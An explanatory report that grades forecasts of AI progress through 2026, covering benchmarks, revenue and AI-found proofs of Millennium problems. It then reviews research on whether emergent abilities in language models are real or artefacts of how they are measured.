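Much of the accuracy of the combined forecast for FrontierMath came from mixing two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the o3 announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

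The participants' written reasons help explain the misses. On Cybench, many remarked that the tasks were hard, without extrapolating from the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they feared scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, participants reasoned that companies were competing for the top score and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 80%.

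The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. The median forecast for a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. In the last category, many participants underestimated how soon a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training, which was enough for the higher rating. They had argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat, which was the other way to qualify.

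Revenue was the largest miss, partly because the starting figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024. But revenue also grew nearly fivefold from the true total at the end of that year, about $6.4 billion. Even a participant who had known that total and expected it to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

These participants were an unusual group, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, but they forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected this later. The group's good scores probably had more to do with the short horizon, since they were forecasting about a year ahead and some of them already knew what o3 could do.

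### The LEAP panel and the end of 2026

In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry, as well as 60 superforecasters. The writer Benjamin Todd joined in August 2025, and a year later he compared his own and others' forecasts with what had happened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives these results.

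| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
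| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

All five outcomes were higher than most forecasters expected. On both benchmarks, AI passed Todd's figure for the end of 2026 a year early. He says three of his five formal forecasts fell within his intervals and the other two were much too slow, partly because he hadn't been sure that the faster trend since 2024 would last. Only his revenue forecast of $225 billion a year for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

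LEAP and the AI Digest survey both included forecasts of FrontierMath scores. In the winter of 2024–25, the median forecast among AI Digest's readers was 40% for the end of 2025. More than six months later, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and most other LEAP forecasters predicted less. The LEAP forecasters had more information and, on the whole, better credentials, yet they expected less progress over a longer period. AI Digest's readers seem to have had either some real advantage on this question or some luck, since similar optimism about SWE-bench Verified had turned out to be wrong.

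### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the story, checked its many dated predictions by calculating a pace for each one. A pace of 1 means that a quantity changed as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast.

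Their overall estimate in February 2026 was about 0.65. The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gives between 0.58 and 0.66, while treating each one separately gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. By July they had more data and raised their estimate to about 0.75.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. Its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion in the scenario. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

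The forecast for the length of coding task that AI could complete is harder to grade because the graph first published with it contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model behind it.

The authors wrote the scenario around the outcome they thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast, so a pace below 1 doesn't show that their own forecasts were too fast on average. The most likely outcome and the median can differ greatly when delays might be very long. Someone may think 2027 the single most likely year for an event and still put more than half the probability on later years. Even at three-quarters of the scenario's pace, AI was progressing much faster than most forecasters had expected.

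### Mathematics

The worst misses came in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey in December 2024. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2024.

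Todd gave a 7% chance of AI doing this by December 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by certain dates. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

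The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, gave 40% for 2030. He started from the fact that the problems were roughly a century old on average and only one had been solved. He was most influenced by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Press reports suggested that Hassabis meant the Navier–Stokes problem. Mayland wondered why the other panellists had not given this remark more weight.

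On 8 September 2026, about twenty months after Hassabis's remark, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to that problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI had found, provided it survived further scrutiny.

#### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. With the viscosity set to one, they are:

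∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is any outside force. The term Δu represents internal friction, and the second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians had not known whether the velocity of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow beyond any limit in a finite time.

The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one settles it. Versions A and B require a proof that smooth flows never break down when no outside force acts. Versions C and D require an example of breakdown and allow a smooth outside force. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) sets out C and D, which OpenAI's system proved. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that this result does not address the versions without a force.

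In OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. Such a flow would normally need a force that also becomes infinite. The proof adds rapid oscillations that absorb the infinite part, so the remaining force is smooth.

The result surprised even the people who ran the system. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the six open Millennium problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked in parallel and produced a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours. That work alone cost millions of dollars in computing.

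How much the system owed to human work is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems with the help of AI from Anthropic and OpenAI. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that they had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI started only after hearing about this work, and he asked whether the model had trained on drafts the pair had typed into an OpenAI product. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The dispute matters to anyone using the result to judge what AI can do without specialists' ideas, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

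#### Where the proofs stand

OpenAI released its proof with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The check rules out gaps in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simple example. Someone could try to write Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, but forget that Lean counts zero as a natural number. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean will still accept it as a statement, though never a proof of it.

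Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. If so, the computer check doesn't verify the written argument. The theorem would still be proved, as long as the Lean statement expresses it correctly.

Mathematicians have since worked through the argument. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rewrites the first half of OpenAI's construction in a more readable form, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) covers the oscillations. On 27 November Lei and Ren, from Fudan University in Shanghai, published a shorter, self-contained proof, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). They also note that Alpöge and Buckmaster have announced a breakdown with no outside force. Todd had written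 in October that validation might take several years. That remains true of the prize, but the theorem now has both a computer-checked proof and a separate human account.

A second Millennium problem followed on 20 November, when Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the result "a moment of enormous historic significance" and expected the path to human understanding to be arduous.

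The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for either result. In September its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) stated that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's process as deliberately unhurried. The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI has said it will not claim the money.

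In October OpenAI also released 722 mathematics papers at once, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without code contained a sign error and have been retracted. According to the Xena blog, the code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. The blogger has no reason to think that the remaining results would fail a proper check, but nobody had finished the checking by November.

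#### Scoring the mathematics forecasts

The researchers' median forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. Todd gave the event a 7% chance of happening by a deadline that it beat by more than a year. The panel gave it a 20% chance, and it happened more than four years before the panel's deadline.

However, LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, so the institute's two-year wait made a "yes" by 2027 almost impossible. Mayland noticed this and gave 2% for that year. His forecast will almost certainly score well, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The same rule may have lowered the panel's forecasts for 2030, in which case the 20% partly reflects doubt that the institute would recognize a solution in time.

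In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. This counts as an overestimate, but he was off by less than a year, far closer than the typical AI researcher. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. His forecast turned out roughly right, though the AI critic Gary Marcus had called it "pure fantasy".

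### Forecasts that were too high

McLau's forecast appears in a yearly review by jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, who collects public predictions and grades them once their dates have passed. Most of the review's predictions for 2025 overestimated AI.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The review marks this false. Readers disagreed about what he had meant, since a program can generate any number of useless lines, but one cited an evaluation that found the claim false even for Anthropic's own code. By late 2026 AI did write most of the code at the leading companies, so the prediction was mainly wrong about timing.

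Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The review grades this "mostly false", though AI's strengths are too uneven for a clear verdict. Musk later expected superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, by the end of 2026.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, which the AI Forecast Ledger counts as a miss. *AI 2027* was more cautious about agents. It predicted that assistants that could order a meal or add up a month's expenses would struggle to attract users that year, and that coding agents would begin changing programmers' work. Both predictions held up. Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

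People outside the companies made bolder claims. One commentator predicted that an improved version of the Chinese agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another predicted a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. The best score by then was about 37%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for a model it released in November 2026, so this forecast was also about a year early. But Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four tasks from a list of hard ones by the end of 2025.

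Todd suggests a rule of thumb that what company leaders expect within six months tends to happen in six to eighteen. The State of AI Report says that most of its own misses were also about timing. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this wrong a year later, but notes that the prediction then came true. Of its ten predictions made in 2025, two came true, five were partly right and three were wrong.

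Some predictions about jobs have turned out much worse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and the country still has too few. The AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton wrong on these grounds. But headcount doesn't test his claim about ability, since hospitals may keep hiring radiologists even if software reads images well.

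### Ability, use and effects

Forecasters for 2025 and 2026 underestimated what AI could do. They also underestimated how much people would use it, as measured by revenue and the share of work done with AI's help. Revenue forecasts were too low in both the AI Digest survey and LEAP.

Forecasts were more accurate about the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by 2026, and Todd finds none. The overestimates came from a smaller group who expected AI to replace workers outright within a year or so, and from people who thought the public would soon be far more worried about AI.

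AI revenue can grow without AI replacing programmers, because a company will pay for a tool that makes its programmers faster long before it can do without them. Epoch AI makes a related point about RE-Bench, which measures skill at AI research. Its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Even a correct forecast of the RE-Bench score is therefore weak evidence of how much work AI will take over.

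Most of this evidence fits Todd's ranking, in which superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders somewhat overestimated it. But even people who expected very fast progress underestimated revenue. The clearest example is the AI Digest survey, whose participants were among the most bullish forecasters and were still too low by a factor of two.

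### How independent are the scorecards?

The same few questions recur across scorecards. The AI Digest survey and LEAP both include FrontierMath, the survey and *AI 2027* both include SWE-bench Verified, and all three include revenue. The Olympiad gold medal counts against the tournament's forecasters and in favour of Yudkowsky, and it is also the only success among the five settled predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger.

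Even scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, because one new kind of model can raise them all. Someone who underestimated reasoning models in early 2025 would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and hacking that year. Dozens of resolved questions may therefore provide only a handful of independent tests. The AI Digest intervals have a similar weakness, because more than a hundred people answered each question and a single surprising result could prove most of them wrong.

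The forecasters overlap as well. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, which the AI Futures Project helped to produce. Lifland, who helped to write and grade *AI 2027*, also gave feedback on Epoch AI's scoring of the survey.

The way forecasts were selected also affects the direction of the errors. Predictions that little will happen next year rarely make headlines, so jessicata's collection leans towards overestimates, as she acknowledges. Todd's article leans towards underestimates, because he set out to test the complaint that AI is overhyped and gave most space to measures on which AI had moved fast. The tournament and LEAP are less prone to this bias, since their organisers fixed the questions and the list of forecasters before anyone knew the answers. Both found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, so this is the most secure finding. The evidence about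 company leaders consists of a few remarks that other people chose to record.

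## Are sudden new abilities real, or an effect of how they are measured?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. This may be partly because abilities appear suddenly as models grow, so small models show no sign of them. Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether the abilities themselves jump or only the scores do. A finer measure could show an ability coming if only the scores jump, but it might show very little in advance if learning itself is abrupt.

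### The curves behind the claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and called them emergent. They plotted scores against training compute for several model families and looked for curves that stay near random guessing and then rise well above it.

On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. The score then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA models, it jumped at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

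Another curve shows scores on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even with about 5 × 10²³ training operations. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a similar-sized model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then beat guessing with 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations and without that change. Extending the flat line, or trusting the developers' explanation of it, would have led to the wrong forecast.

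The model size at which an ability suddenly appears varies. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored better than chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models two to three times as large had not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data.

Wei and colleagues also raised the problem of measurement. They found that on six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even for small models whose scores stayed near the bottom. They still thought scoring rules explained only part of the pattern, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require getting every part of a long answer right.

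### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The best-known objection comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They assume, based on a scaling law, that the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p that the model gives to the right token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and the test gives credit only if all of them are right. If the chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on the others, the chance of getting the whole answer right is:

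p × p × … × p = p^L

The table shows what happens with an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer mistakes per answer, but its score rises only from almost zero to 11%. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the model makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, and its score rises from 11% to 60%. Most of the progress would therefore appear early on a chart of mistakes but late on a chart of scores.

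Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.5 would answer about one question in a thousand correctly, so it would score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. Gaps between model sizes also exaggerate the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a similar way, which weakens the reply from Wei's team. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a test measures how often an underlying score exceeds a pass mark. A model gets full credit for a multiple-choice question as soon as it assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. With four options, raising that probability from 24% to 28% can be enough. If many questions are near that point, a small improvement turns many wrong answers into right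 ones.

The formula is only an approximation. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, and a mistake early in a calculation can ruin everything after it. Their argument requires only that real models behave roughly as the formula predicts.

### Testing the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The share of fully correct answers rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to correct the answer. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from p^L.

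They next examined BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most five of 39 scoring rules showed possible jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two rules, one that requires an exact match and one that marks multiple-choice answers right or wrong. This concentration is meaningful because BIG-bench often scores a task by several rules, not only these two. The LaMDA models' outputs were public, so the team could rescore them. The jumps disappeared when the team replaced right-or-wrong marking with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth.

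Luck may explain some of the claims of sudden new abilities. With more than 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten families of models, there are tens of thousands of curves, and a few would probably resemble a jump by chance.

Finally, the team deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One set of small networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got a similar result by giving credit only when a network identified several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake. These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created the jumps in language models.

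The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some earlier claims of such abilities appear to be mirages. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Does a smoother measure help forecasters?

Many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Someone who wants working programs cares about the last column of the table, and for them the jump is real whatever its cause. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

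This reply shows that jumps can matter, but they may still be predictable. Under the formula, the logarithm of the score equals −L times the loss per token. A forecaster who had measured that loss in small models could extend its trend, convert the result into a score, and foresee where the score would rise steeply.

Finding a smooth measure after seeing the results is not the same as forecasting them. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted how existing models' results would change under different scoring, not what models that had not yet been trained would be able to do. Wei and colleagues had the loss figures for six tasks but couldn't use them to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

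A good estimate of p may also give a bad forecast of the score. If a task needs 100 correct tokens, the model succeeds 22% of the time when p is 0.985 and 61% of the time when p is 0.995, so an error of one percentage point in p becomes an error of almost 40 points in the score. Real tasks are even harder to forecast. A question may have many acceptable answers, and a model may correct its own mistakes, so nobody knows what L should be.

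The smooth measure also requires a task and a set of correct answers. Researchers have developed ways to predict a jump, such as fine-tuning smaller models on the task, but somebody has to think of the task first. The objection therefore works best for abilities that people already measure.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where jumps remained under continuous measures, which give credit for small improvements. This suggests that scoring rules do not cause all the jumps. The team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and compared the scores with pre-training loss instead of model size.

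Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. This helps explain why size alone is a poor guide to scores. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, because Meta used more text and filtered it better.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar test in Chinese), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The researchers suggest that these tasks are harder. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

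For MMLU and C-Eval, the team also tried two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. Both improved markedly once the loss fell below the threshold, which is evidence against the claim that right-or-wrong marking causes every jump. But the Brier score had already been improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues discount this because a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance, but a sceptic could treat it as an early sign of the later improvement. The team also did not repeat the check on the word problems. Most importantly, scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curves get steeper there but don't jump.

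The 2.2 figure applies only to this team's text and way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers can't use it to find their own thresholds. But if such thresholds are common, OpenAI's models would reach new ones sooner, because their loss has been falling much faster since early 2026.

### How learning itself can be abrupt

The strongest evidence for real jumps comes from researchers who follow one model through training and look inside it. Today's language models are transformers, which contain components called attention heads. When the model predicts a token, each head gives a weight to every earlier token, and the model draws most on the tokens with high weights.

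An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dursley". For this to work, another head in an earlier layer must first mark each token with the one before it. Neither head can continue the pattern alone, which may be why the ability appears all at once.

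*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a short window in training when induction heads form and models become better at using earlier text. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with this window, and it also appeared when the researchers trained small models on different data. When they tested a model on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, it was worse after the window than before at predicting a token that broke an earlier pattern, as expected if it had started to copy patterns. In the small model studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as the induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

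Most of the tests that Wei's team collected give the model a few examples in its prompt, so a model that gets better at using examples may improve on all of those tests at once. Krakauer and colleagues mention the argument that many supposedly emergent abilities come from this predictable improvement and from training models to follow instructions.

The timing of an abrupt change can also follow a rule. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length would make the wait about four times as long. No one has shown that such a simple rule holds for the abilities of a full-sized model.

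Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connected these changes to model size. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved versions from each training run. They compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different random starting values for each run. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, while some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

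In these runs, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a continuous measure, so a pass mark can't have created the jump. The researchers then inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it. The earlier version recovered most of the later one's performance, which is good evidence that those patterns were nearly all it had been missing.

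Jumps during training can produce jumps across model sizes. If developers train a small and a large model for the same number of steps, the large one may pass the point where it learns the skill while the small one stops just before it. In the published scores, the ability would then appear only above a certain size, even though the small model might have learned it with more training. But Baherwani and colleagues studied small models and simple language tasks, such as completing a pattern, whereas writing a long program depends on far more than one set of attention patterns.

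### Delayed generalisation

"Grokking", in which a network learns its training examples long before it can solve new ones, is a more extreme case. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on problems with simple rules and found that networks given fewer examples needed more training before they could solve new ones. Anyone who stopped the experiment early would have concluded that the network could not learn the rule.

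Grokking can occur in much simpler systems than language models. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it happens in ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a linear formula while penalising large coefficients. They also calculated limits on how long the delay before the model generalises can last, and showed that changing the training settings can lengthen or remove it. At least in this case, someone who knows the settings can predict the delay.

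It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. Grokking involves going over a small set of examples many times until the network has memorised them, whereas Du and colleagues point out that language models usually haven't fitted all of their training text. A closer parallel is in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), where networks saw each example only once. While they were still doing badly on old and new examples alike, the networks gradually built up internal features that did not yet improve their performance. Then they suddenly mastered the whole task. If large models learn in this way, researchers who examine their internal workings might be able to spot a coming ability before any test score shows it.

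### Many small jumps and a smooth average

If models learn skills suddenly, the loss could be expected to fall in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why it doesn't. Their theory assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta. Each is a fact or basic skill that the model either has or lacks. Models learn the most frequently useful units first, and the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th most useful unit matters for this share of predictions:

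p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Once a model has learned the first n units, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the units it still lacks. Adding up their shares gives:

L(n) − L∞ ∝ n^(−α)

If every unit takes the same number of parameters, a model with twice as many parameters learns twice as many units. The loss then follows a power law in model size, which is the scaling law researchers observe.

Suppose α is 0.4. The most useful unit then matters for about a third of predictions, the tenth for about one in 80 and the hundredth for about one in 2,000. The first few units visibly lower the loss, but the hundredth barely changes it. Doubling the number of units removes about a quarter of the remaining avoidable loss.

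Michaud and colleagues tested the idea with 500 versions of a puzzle. In each version, a network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular places in a string was odd or even. Some versions came up much more often than others. The networks learned each version abruptly, generally starting with the common ones, but the total loss fell smoothly, following a power law. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured how long each drop in the loss took in a similar experiment with 64 tasks, described in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. The drop in the combined loss took 22.6 times as long as the drop for a typical single task.

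These researchers designed their puzzles to have separate skills, and language may not divide so neatly. When Michaud's team tracked the loss on individual tokens in the Pythia models, it dropped at a single model size for some tokens but improved at several sizes for most. Under the theory, this happens because most predictions depend on many units. That makes the theory hard to refute, because it can fit gradual curves as well as sudden ones.

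Other researchers have found hidden jumps in models of real language. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the changes in a model's loss among groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs that were not visible in the overall loss. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a version of Google's BERT model that improved at predicting short phrases in sudden steps while its loss on held-out text fell smoothly.

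Researchers agree less about how the skills fit together. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino" model, which also has separate skills but implies that loss falls with the same exponent for model size and training time. Michaud's theory implies different exponents. Equal exponents seem closer to published results, but neither model fits all the evidence. A smooth fall in loss is therefore compatible with many hidden jumps, but doesn't prove they exist.

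### Tasks that need several skills

A task may need several skills at once, and a model that lacks one of them can fail completely. Suppose a task needs five skills and a model has a 50% chance of having each one, independent of the others. It will have all five only 3% of the time. If the chance for each skill rises to 90%, it will have all five 59% of the time.

This is the same arithmetic as p^L, but here it describes what the model has learned. Partial credit might not reveal the progress, because a model with four of the five skills may still get every part of the answer wrong. Someone would have to know which skills the task requires and test each one separately.

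Sometimes the loss does reveal partial progress. Minniti and colleagues built 32 tasks, each combining a unique skill with one shared by all the tasks. On one task they highlight, the loss fell to a halfway level when the network learned one of its two skills, stayed there for a while, and then dropped sharply when the network learned the other.

In this theory, the time a model takes to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty divided by how often training requires it. The difficulty can drop once the model has learned a simpler skill that it can build on. A change in the training data can therefore change which abilities appear first, even if model size and total compute stay the same.

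### The same training with different luck

Training involves chance, because a random seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Since training is expensive, researchers usually train one model of each size and draw a line through the results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained 200 small transformers at each size. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

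At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that mostly failed. A researcher who followed a single random seed from size to size might see steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seed. Across seeds, however, the share of successful models and their average accuracy both mostly rose gradually.

Suppose that 30% of models of one size succeed at a task, 45% of the next size up and 60% of the size after that. If researchers test one model of each size, the most likely result is that only the largest will succeed. This looks like a threshold, although the chance of success rose by 15 percentage points at each step.

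Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict marking had created the two groups. They replaced it with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, and the groups remained. They also found a real minimum size. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Once models had enough layers, some succeeded at sizes where most still failed. An ability can therefore become possible at a much smaller size than the one at which a typical model has it.

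Training a large language model 80 times would be too expensive, so the team approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of the final layers with random values and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the right format. At 10%, some still scored near zero while others reached at least 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. All the larger models did so with the 10% mixture.

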